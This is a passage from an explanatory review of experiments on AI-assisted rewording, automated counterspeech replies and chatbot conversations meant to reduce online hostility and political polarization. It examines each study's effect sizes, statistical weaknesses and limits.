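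Guidance did not make people more active in the community. The researchers suspect that two effects cancelled out, because a successful post encouraged some users while a post blocked by the software discouraged others. Human moderators also removed about as many posts as before, possibly because the guidance taught some people how to get around the rules. Someone who learns which word triggers the check can disguise it, so the post passes the automated filter and reaches a moderator. Among people who submitted something, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this comparison may be biased, because the feature affected who submitted a post.

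The same could happen with civility. If an agent flags "idiot" in Omar's message, he can write "genius" instead and mean the same thing. A language model would catch more of these substitutions, and it could apply a rule such as "be kind", which no keyword list can express. But moderators can read a keyword rule and know exactly when it will fire, and they would give up some of that control if a model replaced the keyword rules.

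### Whether opponents keep talking

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested whether gentler wording makes people more willing to stay in a conversation with someone they disagree with, which none of the experiments above shows. In each session, six to fifteen people discussed a divisive topic in small groups for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

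The researchers compared sessions without assistance with two kinds of help from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Both kinds suggested a complete message whenever someone posted in the group, so participants could reply without writing a draft. In the individual version, the researchers gave the model only the user's position and instructed it to reinforce that position, even if it was divisive. In the relational version, they also gave it the positions of the others in the group and instructed it to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and sound cooperative while staying consistent with the user's view.

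Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. The correlation would be 1 if people talked only to others with identical views, and around 0 if they mixed at random. With relational help, it fell by 0.135 on average over the session, a significant improvement on sessions without assistance. Individual help did not significantly change the correlation, but it widened the gap in average opinion between groups. The researchers had told the individual assistant to be firm and avoid compromise, so ordinary writing aids may not have the same effect.

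People switched groups about equally often with and without help, but they differed in which groups they moved to. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance during a session, so the mixing came almost entirely from movement between groups. Relational help probably increased mixing by keeping conversations friendly as groups became more diverse, whereas without it messages became more negative as the distance between people's opinions grew. But the researchers did not randomly vary how friendly the conversations were, so this explanation is less certain than the main result.

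In a supplementary experiment, participants saw a standing instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone, but no suggested messages. Participants wrote slightly more positively, but segregation did not fall. The researchers ran these sessions later and did not randomise them together with the others, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that people who know how to be courteous may benefit from seeing a courteous sentence at the right moment.

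### The authenticity objection

In the gun conversations, partners felt better understood after reading sentences that GPT-3 had written. One objection is that they were responding to courtesy that came from the software, not the sender. If Omar acknowledges Dana's reasons during a quarrel, Dana can infer that he has made an effort and perhaps that he is willing to listen. The same words are weaker evidence of either when software wrote them and Omar only had to click once to use them.

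*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, people consistently rated the senders of greetings, thanks and apologies as less warm when identical messages were labelled as written with AI help. The paper proposes that readers treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This explanation predicts no such penalty for cold messages, such as boasts or blame. The penalty would therefore be most likely when a de-escalation agent produces a warm message, as it is meant to.

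The usual reply is that the sender chose the wording. Argyle and colleagues stress that people could edit or refuse every suggestion, and they refused about a third. Someone who picks a sympathy card still expresses sympathy, even though they did not write it. There is also some evidence that the courtesy extended beyond the suggested wording. Senders in the gun conversations became more willing to respect their opponents, and participants who received relational help in the experiment by Huq and colleagues also became more positive in the messages they wrote themselves.

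But choosing a sentence takes much less thought than writing one. Participants in the experiment by Huq and colleagues sent 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted without changing a word. That makes the reply stronger for some rephrasings than for others. If Omar accepts a version of his message without "idiot" in it, he has decided not to insult Dana, and she is right to take it that way. If he accepts "I understand why you want the street closed" without having read her plan, he has told her something false about himself, even though he chose to send it.

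A builder can reduce this problem by having the agent ask Omar what he thinks Dana wants and wait for his answer before helping with the phrasing. But some people will find the question tiresome and skip it, and the results of the standing instruction suggest that much of the benefit comes from making courtesy easy. For everyday use, the safest default is a politer version of the sender's own point, because it implies nothing about what the sender has understood.

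It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if partners knew which messages had been reworded. Argyle and colleagues did not compare partners who knew which messages GPT-3 had reworded with partners who did not. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, relational help reduced segregation even though everyone in an assisted session saw suggestions and so had reason to suspect that others were using them. But suspecting this in general is different from seeing a label on a particular apology, so an operator legally required to label reworded messages should test the agent with the labels on.

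When a platform rewrites messages automatically, it can't defend the change by saying that the sender chose it. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced that the gaming platform would rephrase profanity in chat instead of replacing it with hash marks. In an example quoted in Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, "Hurry TF up!" becomes "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat is notified that the text has changed. That edit loses little, since the player still wants the others to hurry. But if a platform automatically changed "You are incredibly naive" to "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy", it would attribute to the sender respect that they neither felt nor chose to express.

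## Replying in public to hostile comments

After Omar posts his insult, an agent can reply in public to try to change what he writes next and to show the neighbours reading the exchange that somebody objects. Researchers have tested such replies on Twitter (now X) and Reddit since 2015, mostly with messages that people wrote in advance. Several tests found fewer slurs or attacks afterwards, but the effects were small, and approaches that worked in one test often failed in another.

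### Scripted replies to slurs and personal attacks

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 Twitter users who had aimed a racist slur at someone and who often used offensive language. All were white men or people whose profiles did not identify them. Munger sent the same message, a reminder that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them", from accounts that had a cartoon picture of a white man or a Black man and either almost no followers or just over 500. A control group received no reply.

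Only the replies from white men with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Recipients used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week and 0.11 fewer over the first month. After two months, Munger could no longer detect a difference. The estimates for the other three senders were also reductions, and each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment is only modest evidence that the sender's identity made the difference. Replies from a Black man with few followers may have backfired among the 84 people who showed their real name or photo. Those who received one used the slur more often afterwards, though there were probably only about 15 of them.

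*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) varied the message instead. For about six months, a bot replied to personal attacks in two Reddit communities, assembling each reply at random from ready-made phrases. Some replies expressed disapproval, some appealed to values such as respect, and some asked for empathy by pointing out that there are "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen".

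They compared the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply. The share fell from 2.3% to 1.7% after disapproval, from 2.1% to 1.4% after an appeal to values, and from 2.5% to 2.0% after an appeal to empathy. In a comparison group of users who received no reply, it went from 1.9% to 2.0%. The effects of the three kinds of reply did not differ significantly.

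The comparison group is the weak point, because Bilewicz and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. They drew its members from other Reddit communities and picked an arbitrary moment to divide "before" from "after". The bot's recipients, however, had all just attacked someone. People selected at an extreme moment tend to look more ordinary later (regression to the mean), so the recipients could have become less hostile even without the bot.

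Suppose that everyone writes 100 comments in 60 days and that 2% of all comments are attacks. For people who received a reply, the earlier period ends with an attack by design, so it contains about three attacks on average, while the later period contains two. Members of the comparison group had to have made at least one attack in the earlier period, which raises their average for that period only to about 2.3. Even if the replies did nothing, the recipients would therefore appear to improve by 0.7 percentage points more than the comparison group, which is about as large as the effects in the study. The distortion would be smaller for people who comment more often, so the replies may still have helped.

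### Empathy, warnings and humour

The main evidence for empathy comes from *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021), a randomised experiment on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages. The researchers sent each user an empathy-based reply, a warning about consequences, a humorous reply or nothing. They modelled the replies on messages that campaigning organisations already use. Empathy-based replies increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 SD and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 SD. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

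Some of the same researchers then tested different ways of appealing to empathy. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, studied 2,102 people who had posted xenophobic tweets. Human-run accounts replied to 1,470 of them with templated messages, and the rest received no reply. One version asked the user to imagine reading the post as a member of the group it attacked. Another asked the user to think of the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter. A third, like the empathy replies of 2021, relayed the experience of someone from the group, such as a friend or colleague. A fourth only expressed disapproval of the language.

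The follow-up supports the finding about deletion more than the finding about later behaviour. Of the people who received any of the three appeals to empathy, 8.7% deleted their post, compared with 5.1% of the control group, who received no reply. This is an effect of 0.14 SD. If deletion was similarly common in the earlier experiment, the 0.2 SD effect there would mean about five extra deletions per 100 people. Of those who received a disapproving reply, 6.6% deleted their post, which was not significantly different from the control group or the individual appeals to empathy. Xenophobic posts made up 0.3% of later tweets after an appeal to empathy, compared with 0.6% in the control group, but this difference was not significant either.

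The replies may also have affected bystanders. Posts that drew an appeal to empathy received 0.9 likes on average, compared with 2.0 in the control group. Part of that gap arises because Gennaro and colleagues recorded zero likes for deleted posts, and the result was no longer significant at the 5% level once they adjusted for multiple tests. The original posters answered the replies 418 times. Of those answers, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

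Other evidence on humour is also mixed. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, cite research in which jokes eased hostility among online gamers, but also a small experiment in which a humorous video was no better than a serious one at reducing harmful attitudes. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, found that sarcasm sometimes helped, especially where organised extreme groups were active. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate. But people chose when to be sarcastic or plain, so the threads may have differed in ways the analysis did not account for.

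### Seven styles of reply on Reddit

Hemphill and colleagues ran a much larger test with the insult detector described earlier. Between November 2019 and April 2020, they identified 26,298 Reddit users who had posted a personal insult and assigned 2,955 of them to receive one reply from a bot. The bot chose at random from 35 replies that the team had written by hand in seven styles: apologising, appreciating, avoiding, compromising, confronting, smoothing and posting a meme. The first six styles come from earlier research on managing conflict, and the team added memes because they are common on Reddit.

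The bot chose its replies at random, so it could endorse an argument that nobody on the team had read. One appreciative reply began, "You are in the right here", and a compromising one began, "I agree with you on this stuff". If the bot had posted either under Omar's insult, everyone reading the thread would have seen a bystander apparently opposing the closure of Mill Street. The risk of steering people this way is small, and an operator can remove it by deleting such lines.

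The overall results don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults. People who received a reply were about as likely as the control group to insult someone in the following week (an odds ratio of 1.013, where 1 means no difference). The reply had no significant overall effect on the share of their comments that were insults. The average number of insults that week was 1.14 in the control group and between 1.17 and 1.28 in the seven treated groups. The abstract also concludes that appreciation worked best.

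The case for a reduction rests on a model of how many insults people posted. It estimates a different effect for people who had insulted others more or less often in the previous month:

insults with a reply ÷ insults without a reply = 1.064 × 0.987^p

Here p is the percentage of a person's comments in the previous month that were insults. For someone with no earlier insults, the model predicts 6.4% more insults after a reply. Each extra percentage point multiplies the ratio by 0.987, so the ratio reaches 1 at ln(1.064) ÷ −ln(0.987), or about 4.7%. This is a high threshold, equal to about one insult in every 21 comments. Above it, the model predicts fewer insults after a reply. For example, it predicts about 7% fewer for someone whose rate was 10%, but 5% more for someone whose rate was 1%.

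This calculation only works if p is in percentage points. If the model recorded 5% as 0.05, a reply would predict more insults at every possible rate. We can confirm the unit from another number in the same model, where each unit of p multiplies the expected number of insults by 1.079, with or without a reply. If a unit is one percentage point, someone with a rate of 10% would post about twice as many insults as someone with a rate of zero, which is plausible. It is hard to believe that a unit is the full range from 0% to 100%, because someone who had posted only insults would then go on to post just 8% more insults than someone who had posted none.

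Another reason to doubt the reduction among frequent insulters is that the model covers 9,229 people, apparently only those who insulted someone again. Randomisation makes the groups comparable before the reply, but they may no longer be comparable once researchers select people by what they did afterwards. For example, if a reply persuaded some of the milder insulters to stop, the remaining group would contain a larger share of persistent ones.

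The other reason is that the model of insults as a share of all comments gives the opposite result. It estimates that this share rose among frequent insulters after a reply. Both results could be true if these people posted less of everything, as Hemphill and colleagues suggest, in which case Omar would post less without becoming more civil.

For appreciation, the formula is 1.318 × 0.949^p, which falls below 1 when p exceeds about 5.3%. The table shows the same calculation for every style, for people with earlier rates of 1% and 10%. The last column comes from the separate model of insults as a share of comments.

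| Style | Example | Number of insults, earlier rate 1% | Number of insults, earlier rate 10% | Share of comments, earlier rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciating | "I love this sub when we stay friendly." | 25% more | 22% fewer | Lower |
| Confronting | "Just stop with the insults already." | 6% more | 22% fewer | Higher |
| Avoiding | "Yikes, this is too much. Watch out people." | 3% fewer | 6% fewer | Lower |
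| Compromising | "I get what you're saying. Let's try to stay calm though." | 12% fewer | 8% fewer | Higher |
| Apologising | "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark ..." | 1% fewer | No change | Higher |
| Meme | A picture or animation about staying calm | 1% more | 21% more | Lower |
| Smoothing | "Whoo, this got intense! Everyone alright?" | 33% more | 33% more | Lower |

For frequent insulters, only appreciation and avoidance show a reduction in both models, and the effect of avoidance on the number of insults was not statistically significant. The paper's text lists no significant effect of smoothing or compromising on the number of insults, but its estimates show a significant increase for smoothing and a significant decrease for compromising. Hemphill and colleagues then advise moderators against compromising replies.

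Multiple comparisons make any ranking of the styles less certain. For each of seven styles and three outcomes, the paper estimates the style's effect and how that effect varies with earlier insults, which makes 42 estimates. About two would be significant at the 5% level by luck alone. The paper has far more than two, so luck is probably not the whole explanation, but the conflicting directions suggest that the results depend heavily on the choice of model. A few prolific people could also have a large influence. Only 269 people received appreciation, and perhaps 100 of them insulted someone again. Hemphill and colleagues say that they did not set out to test individual styles formally. The result for appreciation justifies another experiment, but it is too uncertain to build an agent around.

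Regression to the mean is less of a problem here than in the study by Bilewicz and colleagues, because the randomised control group had also just insulted someone. But it undermines the paper's remark that people behaved better after a reply than their earlier behaviour would predict. If one of a person's ten comments was an insult, that 10% rate will usually fall whether or not a bot replies.

Memes and replies that avoided the conflict earned the most upvotes from other Reddit users, but memes also predicted more insults from frequent insulters. Upvotes were therefore not a reliable sign that a reply had calmed the insulter, and an operator who judged the bot by them might choose memes.

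### Replies written by a language model

A language model can respond to what a person wrote, which should avoid some of the awkwardness of scripted replies. In an early field test, described in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 GPT-4 replies under Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. They wanted to make the tweets less popular, so they measured likes per view rather than how the people who wrote them behaved later.

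Hostile tweets that started a discussion and gained at least ten views got 23% fewer likes per view with a reply than without one. Among those that gained at least 100 views, the difference was 8% and not significant. A reply had no significant effect when the hostile tweet was itself a reply to someone. Podolak and colleagues suggest that readers notice a response under a main post but miss one deep in a thread.

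People checked every draft before it went out and rejected 406 of 1,282, nearly a third. In 238 of those cases, the classifier had wrongly identified the tweet as hateful. Others were off-topic, poor or factually wrong. The checking may have made the groups slightly less comparable, because tweets could be dropped for bad drafts only in the group due to receive replies.

The most informative test of AI-written replies is less encouraging. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports an experiment on 2,664 X users who had posted hateful messages in June and July 2024. Some users received replies that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had tailored to their posts. Others received generic replies that people had written in advance. Each reply either expressed empathy or warned about consequences, such as damage to the poster's reputation. A fifth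 group received no reply. The researchers tracked all the users for two weeks.

| Reply | People who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per person | Change in average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Scripted warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |
| Scripted empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI-written empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |

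Only the scripted warning significantly reduced later hateful posts, by about one per person. People who received AI-written empathy were significantly less likely to delete their post than people who received nothing. Scripted empathy had almost the same effect on deletion, though it fell just short of significance, so AI writing alone can't explain the poor result for empathy.

Scripted replies also did better than AI-written ones when the two were compared directly. AI-written warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts per person than scripted warnings, and AI-written empathetic replies led to higher toxicity than scripted ones. Compared with no reply, though, neither kind of AI-written reply significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity. The evidence that tailored replies did worse than scripted ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people more hateful.

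All these effects are fragile. Bär and colleagues made 12 comparisons with the control group and found two significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would make about one comparison in 20 significant. If the five groups were of equal size, the difference in deletions between getting an empathetic AI-written reply and getting no reply is about 18 people. Still, nothing in the results suggests that tailoring helped.

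Bär and colleagues suspect that people realised a language model had written the tailored replies and felt deceived, but they did not measure this. Another possibility is that a specific reply gives a hostile person more to argue with than "please stop" does. Better writing might not solve either problem. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and noticed no qualitative difference in what it wrote.

More context might help if the builder chooses it carefully. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of adapting an older Meta model's replies to the community, the conversation and the user. Recruited readers rated some of the simpler versions, which drew on the conversation and the user's earlier posts, as more suitable and persuasive than generic replies. They rated several other versions worse than the generic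 ones. A reply that impresses these readers may still annoy the person it is meant for.

Current models are much more capable than those in any of these experiments and may do better. But field tests of new models are slow to appear, partly because outside researchers have little access to the big platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can change parts of the service without the company's cooperation.

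### Why empathy works in some tests and not in others

Empathy increased deletions on Twitter in 2021 and seems to have reduced them on X in 2024. On Reddit it did about as well as disapproval. These results may differ partly because researchers used "empathy" to mean different things. Schirch and colleagues note that studies often don't specify whether they mean empathy for the victim or for the attacker. In the study by Bilewicz and colleagues, the empathy message was about the victim, but the disapproval message began by sympathising with the attacker ("i hear you, bro"). The study therefore compared empathy for the victim with empathy for the attacker plus a rebuke. Munger's message also mixed empathy with a rebuke.

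The target of the hostility matters too. On Twitter, Hangartner and colleagues replied to people who had attacked a group, often with no member of that group in the conversation. Describing how one person feels can make the group seem more real. Omar already sees Dana as a real person, and he thinks she started the quarrel. If a stranger asks him to consider her feelings, he may conclude that the stranger has taken her side. This would explain why an appeal to empathy has less of an advantage in personal quarrels, though no experiment here has compared the two situations directly.

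Which reply works best can also depend on the outcome measured. Deleting a post takes one click and may reflect embarrassment, while posting less hate for a month requires a change of habit. In the 2024 experiment, people who received empathetic replies written by AI deleted fewer posts than the control group. They also wrote slightly fewer hateful posts afterwards, but that difference was not significant. A builder who looked only at deletions would reject a reply that they might have kept based on later posts.

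Bär and colleagues expected their scripted messages to work because they had based them on earlier research. They note that X had reportedly become more hostile by the time of their experiment, and suggest that people there faced fewer repercussions for hateful posts. That might make an appeal to conscience less effective, but it doesn't explain why a warning did better, unless some recipients still worried about their reputation outside X. The conflicting results may also be partly due to chance, since the effects in all these experiments are small.

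For a forum like the one in Dana and Omar's town, the safest starting point is a short scripted reminder of the rules, without any judgement about who is right. Moderators can read every possible reply beforehand and easily test whether the reminder works better than not replying. The choice of sender also needs testing, because Munger's most successful messages appeared to come from a well-followed member of the recipient's own group. A respected neighbour could fill that role, but an openly automated account could not. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, based on a workshop that the German research institute funded, describes how AI could help such people decide whether to respond and what to say. The neighbour would still have to be willing to face any abuse in response.

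## Talking privately with hostile or polarised people

After Omar calls Dana an idiot, an agent can message him privately, ask him questions and respond to his answers, without making him defend himself in front of the neighbours. Human moderators could do the same, but patiently questioning someone who has just insulted another member is draining, and few try. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues tested whether chatbots could do this instead on Reddit.

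The researchers approached the moderators of 58 communities. Seven joined, each with between 464,000 and 37 million members. The software looked for comments that moderators or their automated filters had removed and that the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, also rated as probably toxic. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but some remain. The paper prints a random sample of ten of these comments, and one, with a toxicity score of 0.91, seems to be a joke about teaching a pet to obey a swear word.

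Of the 7,393 users who received an invitation, 893 (12%) agreed to take part, without payment. The researchers then randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and the other 340 to a control group with no chatbot. Because people agreed before they were assigned, both groups were made up of users willing to talk. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, both much weaker than current models.

### Five chatbots in two waves

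The experiment ran from August 2023 to April 2024. The researchers replaced the three original chatbots with two new ones in December, after seeing many conversations fail in the same way.

| Chatbot | Wave | Opening question | Instructions | People assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | Why did you write this? (quoting the removed comment) | Help the user understand why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
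| Narrative | 1 | The same | Do so with stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing | 98 |
| Norms | 1 | The same | Do so by pointing to the community's rules and to how few people post toxic content | 101 |
| Productive conversations | 2 | What makes online conversations productive or unproductive? | Help the user reflect on their behaviour in general, casually and without judging | 135 |
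| Not proud | 2 | Have you ever behaved online in ways you aren't proud of? | The same | 113 |

The opening question in the first wave prompted many people to justify themselves. They said the other person had started it, or that the chatbot lacked the context to understand the comment. "I only act toxic to other people acting toxic," one wrote, which is how each side sees itself in a conflict spiral. Others found the chatbots condescending, and one user asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" This reaction was especially common when the chatbots told stories or cited rules.

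Stories may have worked for the canvassers but failed for the chatbot because they were used differently. Canvassers described the experience of a particular immigrant, often someone they knew. The narrative chatbot had instructions to tell cautionary tales about bad behaviour to a person it had just accused of behaving badly.

Among users who answered the opening question, the share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. In the second wave, people thanked the chatbots and asked for advice, and some described loneliness or a childhood in which they had learned always to push back. But the researchers counted any examination of one's own behaviour as reflection, whether or not the person regretted it, including one participant's remark that they "enjoy being able to vent out vitriol".

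The new chatbots may not account for all of the improvement, because the invitation also changed. The first wave's invitation mentioned the removed comment, and about 20% of users accepted. The second wave's invitation asked only about how they interacted on Reddit, and about 9% accepted. Users who wanted to argue about the removal had less reason to reply to the second invitation. The mix of GPT models also changed over the same months.

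An operator choosing between the two approaches should compare conversations per invitation as well as per participant. If everyone who accepted had chatted, 1,000 invitations would have produced about 24 reflective conversations and 58 hostile ones in the first wave, and about 31 reflective and 10 hostile ones in the second. The gentler approach in the second wave would have led to far fewer hostile conversations but only slightly more reflective ones.

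### No measurable change in behaviour

Foote and colleagues compared each user's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They measured the average toxicity score, the share of comments scoring at least 0.5, and how much the user posted, both in that community and across Reddit. They also recorded whether moderators removed another of the user's comments in the following four weeks and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

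None of the five chatbots significantly changed any of these measures, and pooling the results within each wave showed no significant effect either. In the second wave, about 60% of the control group had another comment removed. Talking to a chatbot changed that rate by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of about 8 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

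The comparison includes everyone assigned to a chatbot, even those who never answered its opening question. Half of the conversations had no more than three messages from each side. The result is realistic because an operator would see the same low engagement, but it may understate the effect on people who talked at length.

The researchers consider several reasons why so much apparent goodwill did not show up in participants' toxicity scores. Participants may have said what they thought the chatbot or the researchers wanted to hear. They may also have been sincere but unable to follow through. Many already knew that their behaviour was wrong, so they learned little from a chatbot that helped them see this. Or they may have improved in ways the scores don't capture, such as by helping other users more.

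Another explanation is that people who had good conversations already posted few toxic comments, so they had little room to improve. This is supported by the fact that users with the most toxic comments before the experiment tended to have the most hostile conversations. The removal figures fit this explanation less well, because if about 60% of people had another comment removed within a month, many of them had room to improve. However, moderators also remove comments for reasons other than hostility.

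Neither reflection nor hostility in a conversation predicted how the person's behaviour changed afterwards. This makes it less likely that the chatbots helped some users and provoked others, with the effects cancelling out. It also means that an operator can't treat remorse in the transcripts as a sign of success. If Omar tells the chatbot that he regrets calling Dana an idiot, he may mean it and still insult her under the bin post.

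### Arguing with paid participants

Researchers have had more success with paid participants, at least on the outcomes they measured, mostly opinions and feelings reported straight after a chat. These participants were not in trouble for insulting anyone. The chatbots talked to them about politics, usually by presenting a view they disagreed with.

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested whether it matters how a chatbot disagrees. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults, GPT-4o-mini argued against each person's most extreme view on one of four issues, such as gun regulation. It was blunt with some participants, while with others it acknowledged their points, hedged its own, and ended each message with active listening, such as asking a question. The first experiment also included a version with the same receptive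 language but no active listening. A control group chatted with the model about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Both styles made opinions less extreme than in the control group, by 0.28 SD for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 SD for the listening one, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (the middle) to 5 (the extreme). The SD here is the spread in how much people changed, so these figures are not directly comparable with the canvassing effects. They come from pooling the experiments, and the first experiment alone showed no significant difference between the groups' opinions.

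Only the listening chatbot made people feel better about humans who disagreed with them. Compared with the control group, people who talked to it rated those opponents 0.23 SD higher on a scale of warmth and 0.31 SD more favourably on a list of traits such as selfishness and intelligence. Warmth ratings were 0.55 SD higher with the listening chatbot than with the blunt one, which implies that the blunt one left people colder towards their opponents than the control chat about firefighters did. The trait ratings show no such harm. These results resemble the canvassing research, in which good listening improved people's opinion of the speaker but did not make the conversations more persuasive.

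An agent can also change people's opinions with little effect on how they feel about their opponents. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a paper from the German economic research institute ZEW, GPT-4o had six minutes to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale on US support for Ukraine. Of those who talked to it, 33% ended up closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. Most people in both groups didn't change their position. Participants reported understanding their opponents better, but they did not like them more or see them as sharing more of their moral values.

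The control group's chatbot, which the paper calls neutral, was instructed to make people more confident in their existing views. The experiment therefore compared two chatbots that pushed people in different directions, although opinions in the control group barely moved on average. The midpoint stood for keeping aid at its current level, which is itself a policy position. Moving people towards it is steering, even if the aim is moderation, and a partisan could choose a different target.

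Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with two alternatives. Some participants talked to another participant who could earn a dollar for moving them towards the middle, and others read the list of arguments. People's average distance from the midpoint fell by roughly 10%, and the three methods did not differ significantly. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most, but enjoyment did not predict whether they changed their minds. In the chatbot conversations, people who received more arguments tended to move less.

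Some of that shift may be regression to the mean. The experiment excluded people who started at the midpoint, so random changes in the other participants' answers would tend to move the average towards it, and there was no untreated group to show how large this effect was. The participants who did the persuading also moved slightly towards the middle, perhaps for the same reason or because they also read the arguments.

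### Warmer feelings without changed opinions

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a Democrat or a Republican. Each of the 1,983 US participants chose an issue they cared about, and the chatbot agreed or disagreed with them on it. The researchers expected the largest effects when the chatbot broke the usual link between party and opinion, for example when a Republican chatbot agreed with a Democrat who opposed tariffs.

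Before the chat, people rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other party on a 100-point scale. Compared with talking to an agreeing member of their own party, talking to an agreeing opponent narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making people warmer towards the other party. Talking to a disagreeing member of their own party narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler towards their own side. Both results count as lower affective polarization, but liking your own side less doesn't help the people on the other side.

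People also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, while their own positions stayed the same. This makes the method attractive for an agent that should calm people without steering their opinions. But participants found these chats less satisfying than talking to someone from their own party who agreed with them, and were less willing to have similar discussions in future. The researchers doubt that entrenched partisans would seek out such chats.

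In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) changed the participant's role instead. Of 527 Americans, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 and the other 58 wrote an essay. Some of the chatbot group defended their own view on a political issue, while others argued against their own view and the chatbot defended it. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot debated to win or looked for common ground, and whether it offered a £1 bonus for a good performance.

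People who defended their own view to a chatbot softened more than those who played devil's advocate, although classroom studies had suggested the reverse. Defending one's own view narrowed the gap in feelings between people who agreed and disagreed on the issue by 0.21 SD more, and moved opinions 0.20 SD further towards the other side. This is probably because people who defended their own view had to read the chatbot's best case against it, whereas the devil's advocates read fluent arguments for what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates didn't argue the assigned side at all.

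Among people defending their own view, the combative chatbot did about as well as the cooperative one. This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that bluntness did harm, but the framing may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues presented the exchange as a role-playing game with a sparring partner, so a combative reply was part of the game. Someone who had only written down an opinion might take the same reply as an attack. The bonus did not affect participants' feelings.

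### How long the effects lasted

The improvements in feelings faded quickly wherever researchers checked. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the gap in feelings had widened again when participants returned two weeks later. But the researchers then asked about opponents on a different issue, so the result can't show whether people still felt warmer towards those they had first discussed. Kim, Seckin and colleagues provide clearer evidence, because 82% of their participants answered a follow-up at least four weeks later. Almost every effect had gone by then, including all the changes in warmth, though people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. Hruschka and Appel did not run a follow-up.

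The changes in opinion lasted longer than the goodwill. A month after the Ukraine chats, Walter still found a significant effect on opinions in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to a persuasive GPT-4o chatbot remained after a month. An agent that both argues and listens may therefore still influence people's opinions after the goodwill has gone, even if its operator wanted only the goodwill.

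### Why the Reddit result was different

One possible explanation is that the Reddit experiment involved different people, who had recently posted something toxic and were not paid to be cooperative. Private chats may suit people who avoid arguments better than people who have recently been in one, as the Reddit users had. In *Conversational Agents Powered by Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Understanding* (Kim, Dennis and Smith, 2025), people who were nervous about discussing politics with opponents became more willing to learn about opposing views after talking to an AI than after reading an article.

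Strong opinions alone don't seem to make people impossible to persuade. Hruschka and Appel chose each participant's most extreme view, and in Walter's Ukraine experiment some people at both ends of the scale moved all the way to the midpoint. But someone can hold an extreme opinion politely, so these findings are weak evidence about hostile users.

The Reddit experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. The 88% of users who didn't accept the invitation can't account for the null result, because everyone in the control group had also accepted it. If hostile participants were the only reason for the null result, the reflective ones should have improved, but their behaviour changed no more than anyone else's. There were so few reflective conversations, though, that the researchers could easily have missed a small difference.

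The other explanation is that changing what people say they think or feel is easier than changing what they do. The most relevant evidence is a small test in Hruschka and Appel's second experiment. During the chat, participants who talked to the listening chatbot became more receptive in their own writing. They also reported more willingness to talk to a human opponent than people who had talked to the blunt chatbot. They then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, and these replies were no more receptive than those of the other groups, even though the participants were paid, cooperative and writing minutes after a pleasant conversation.

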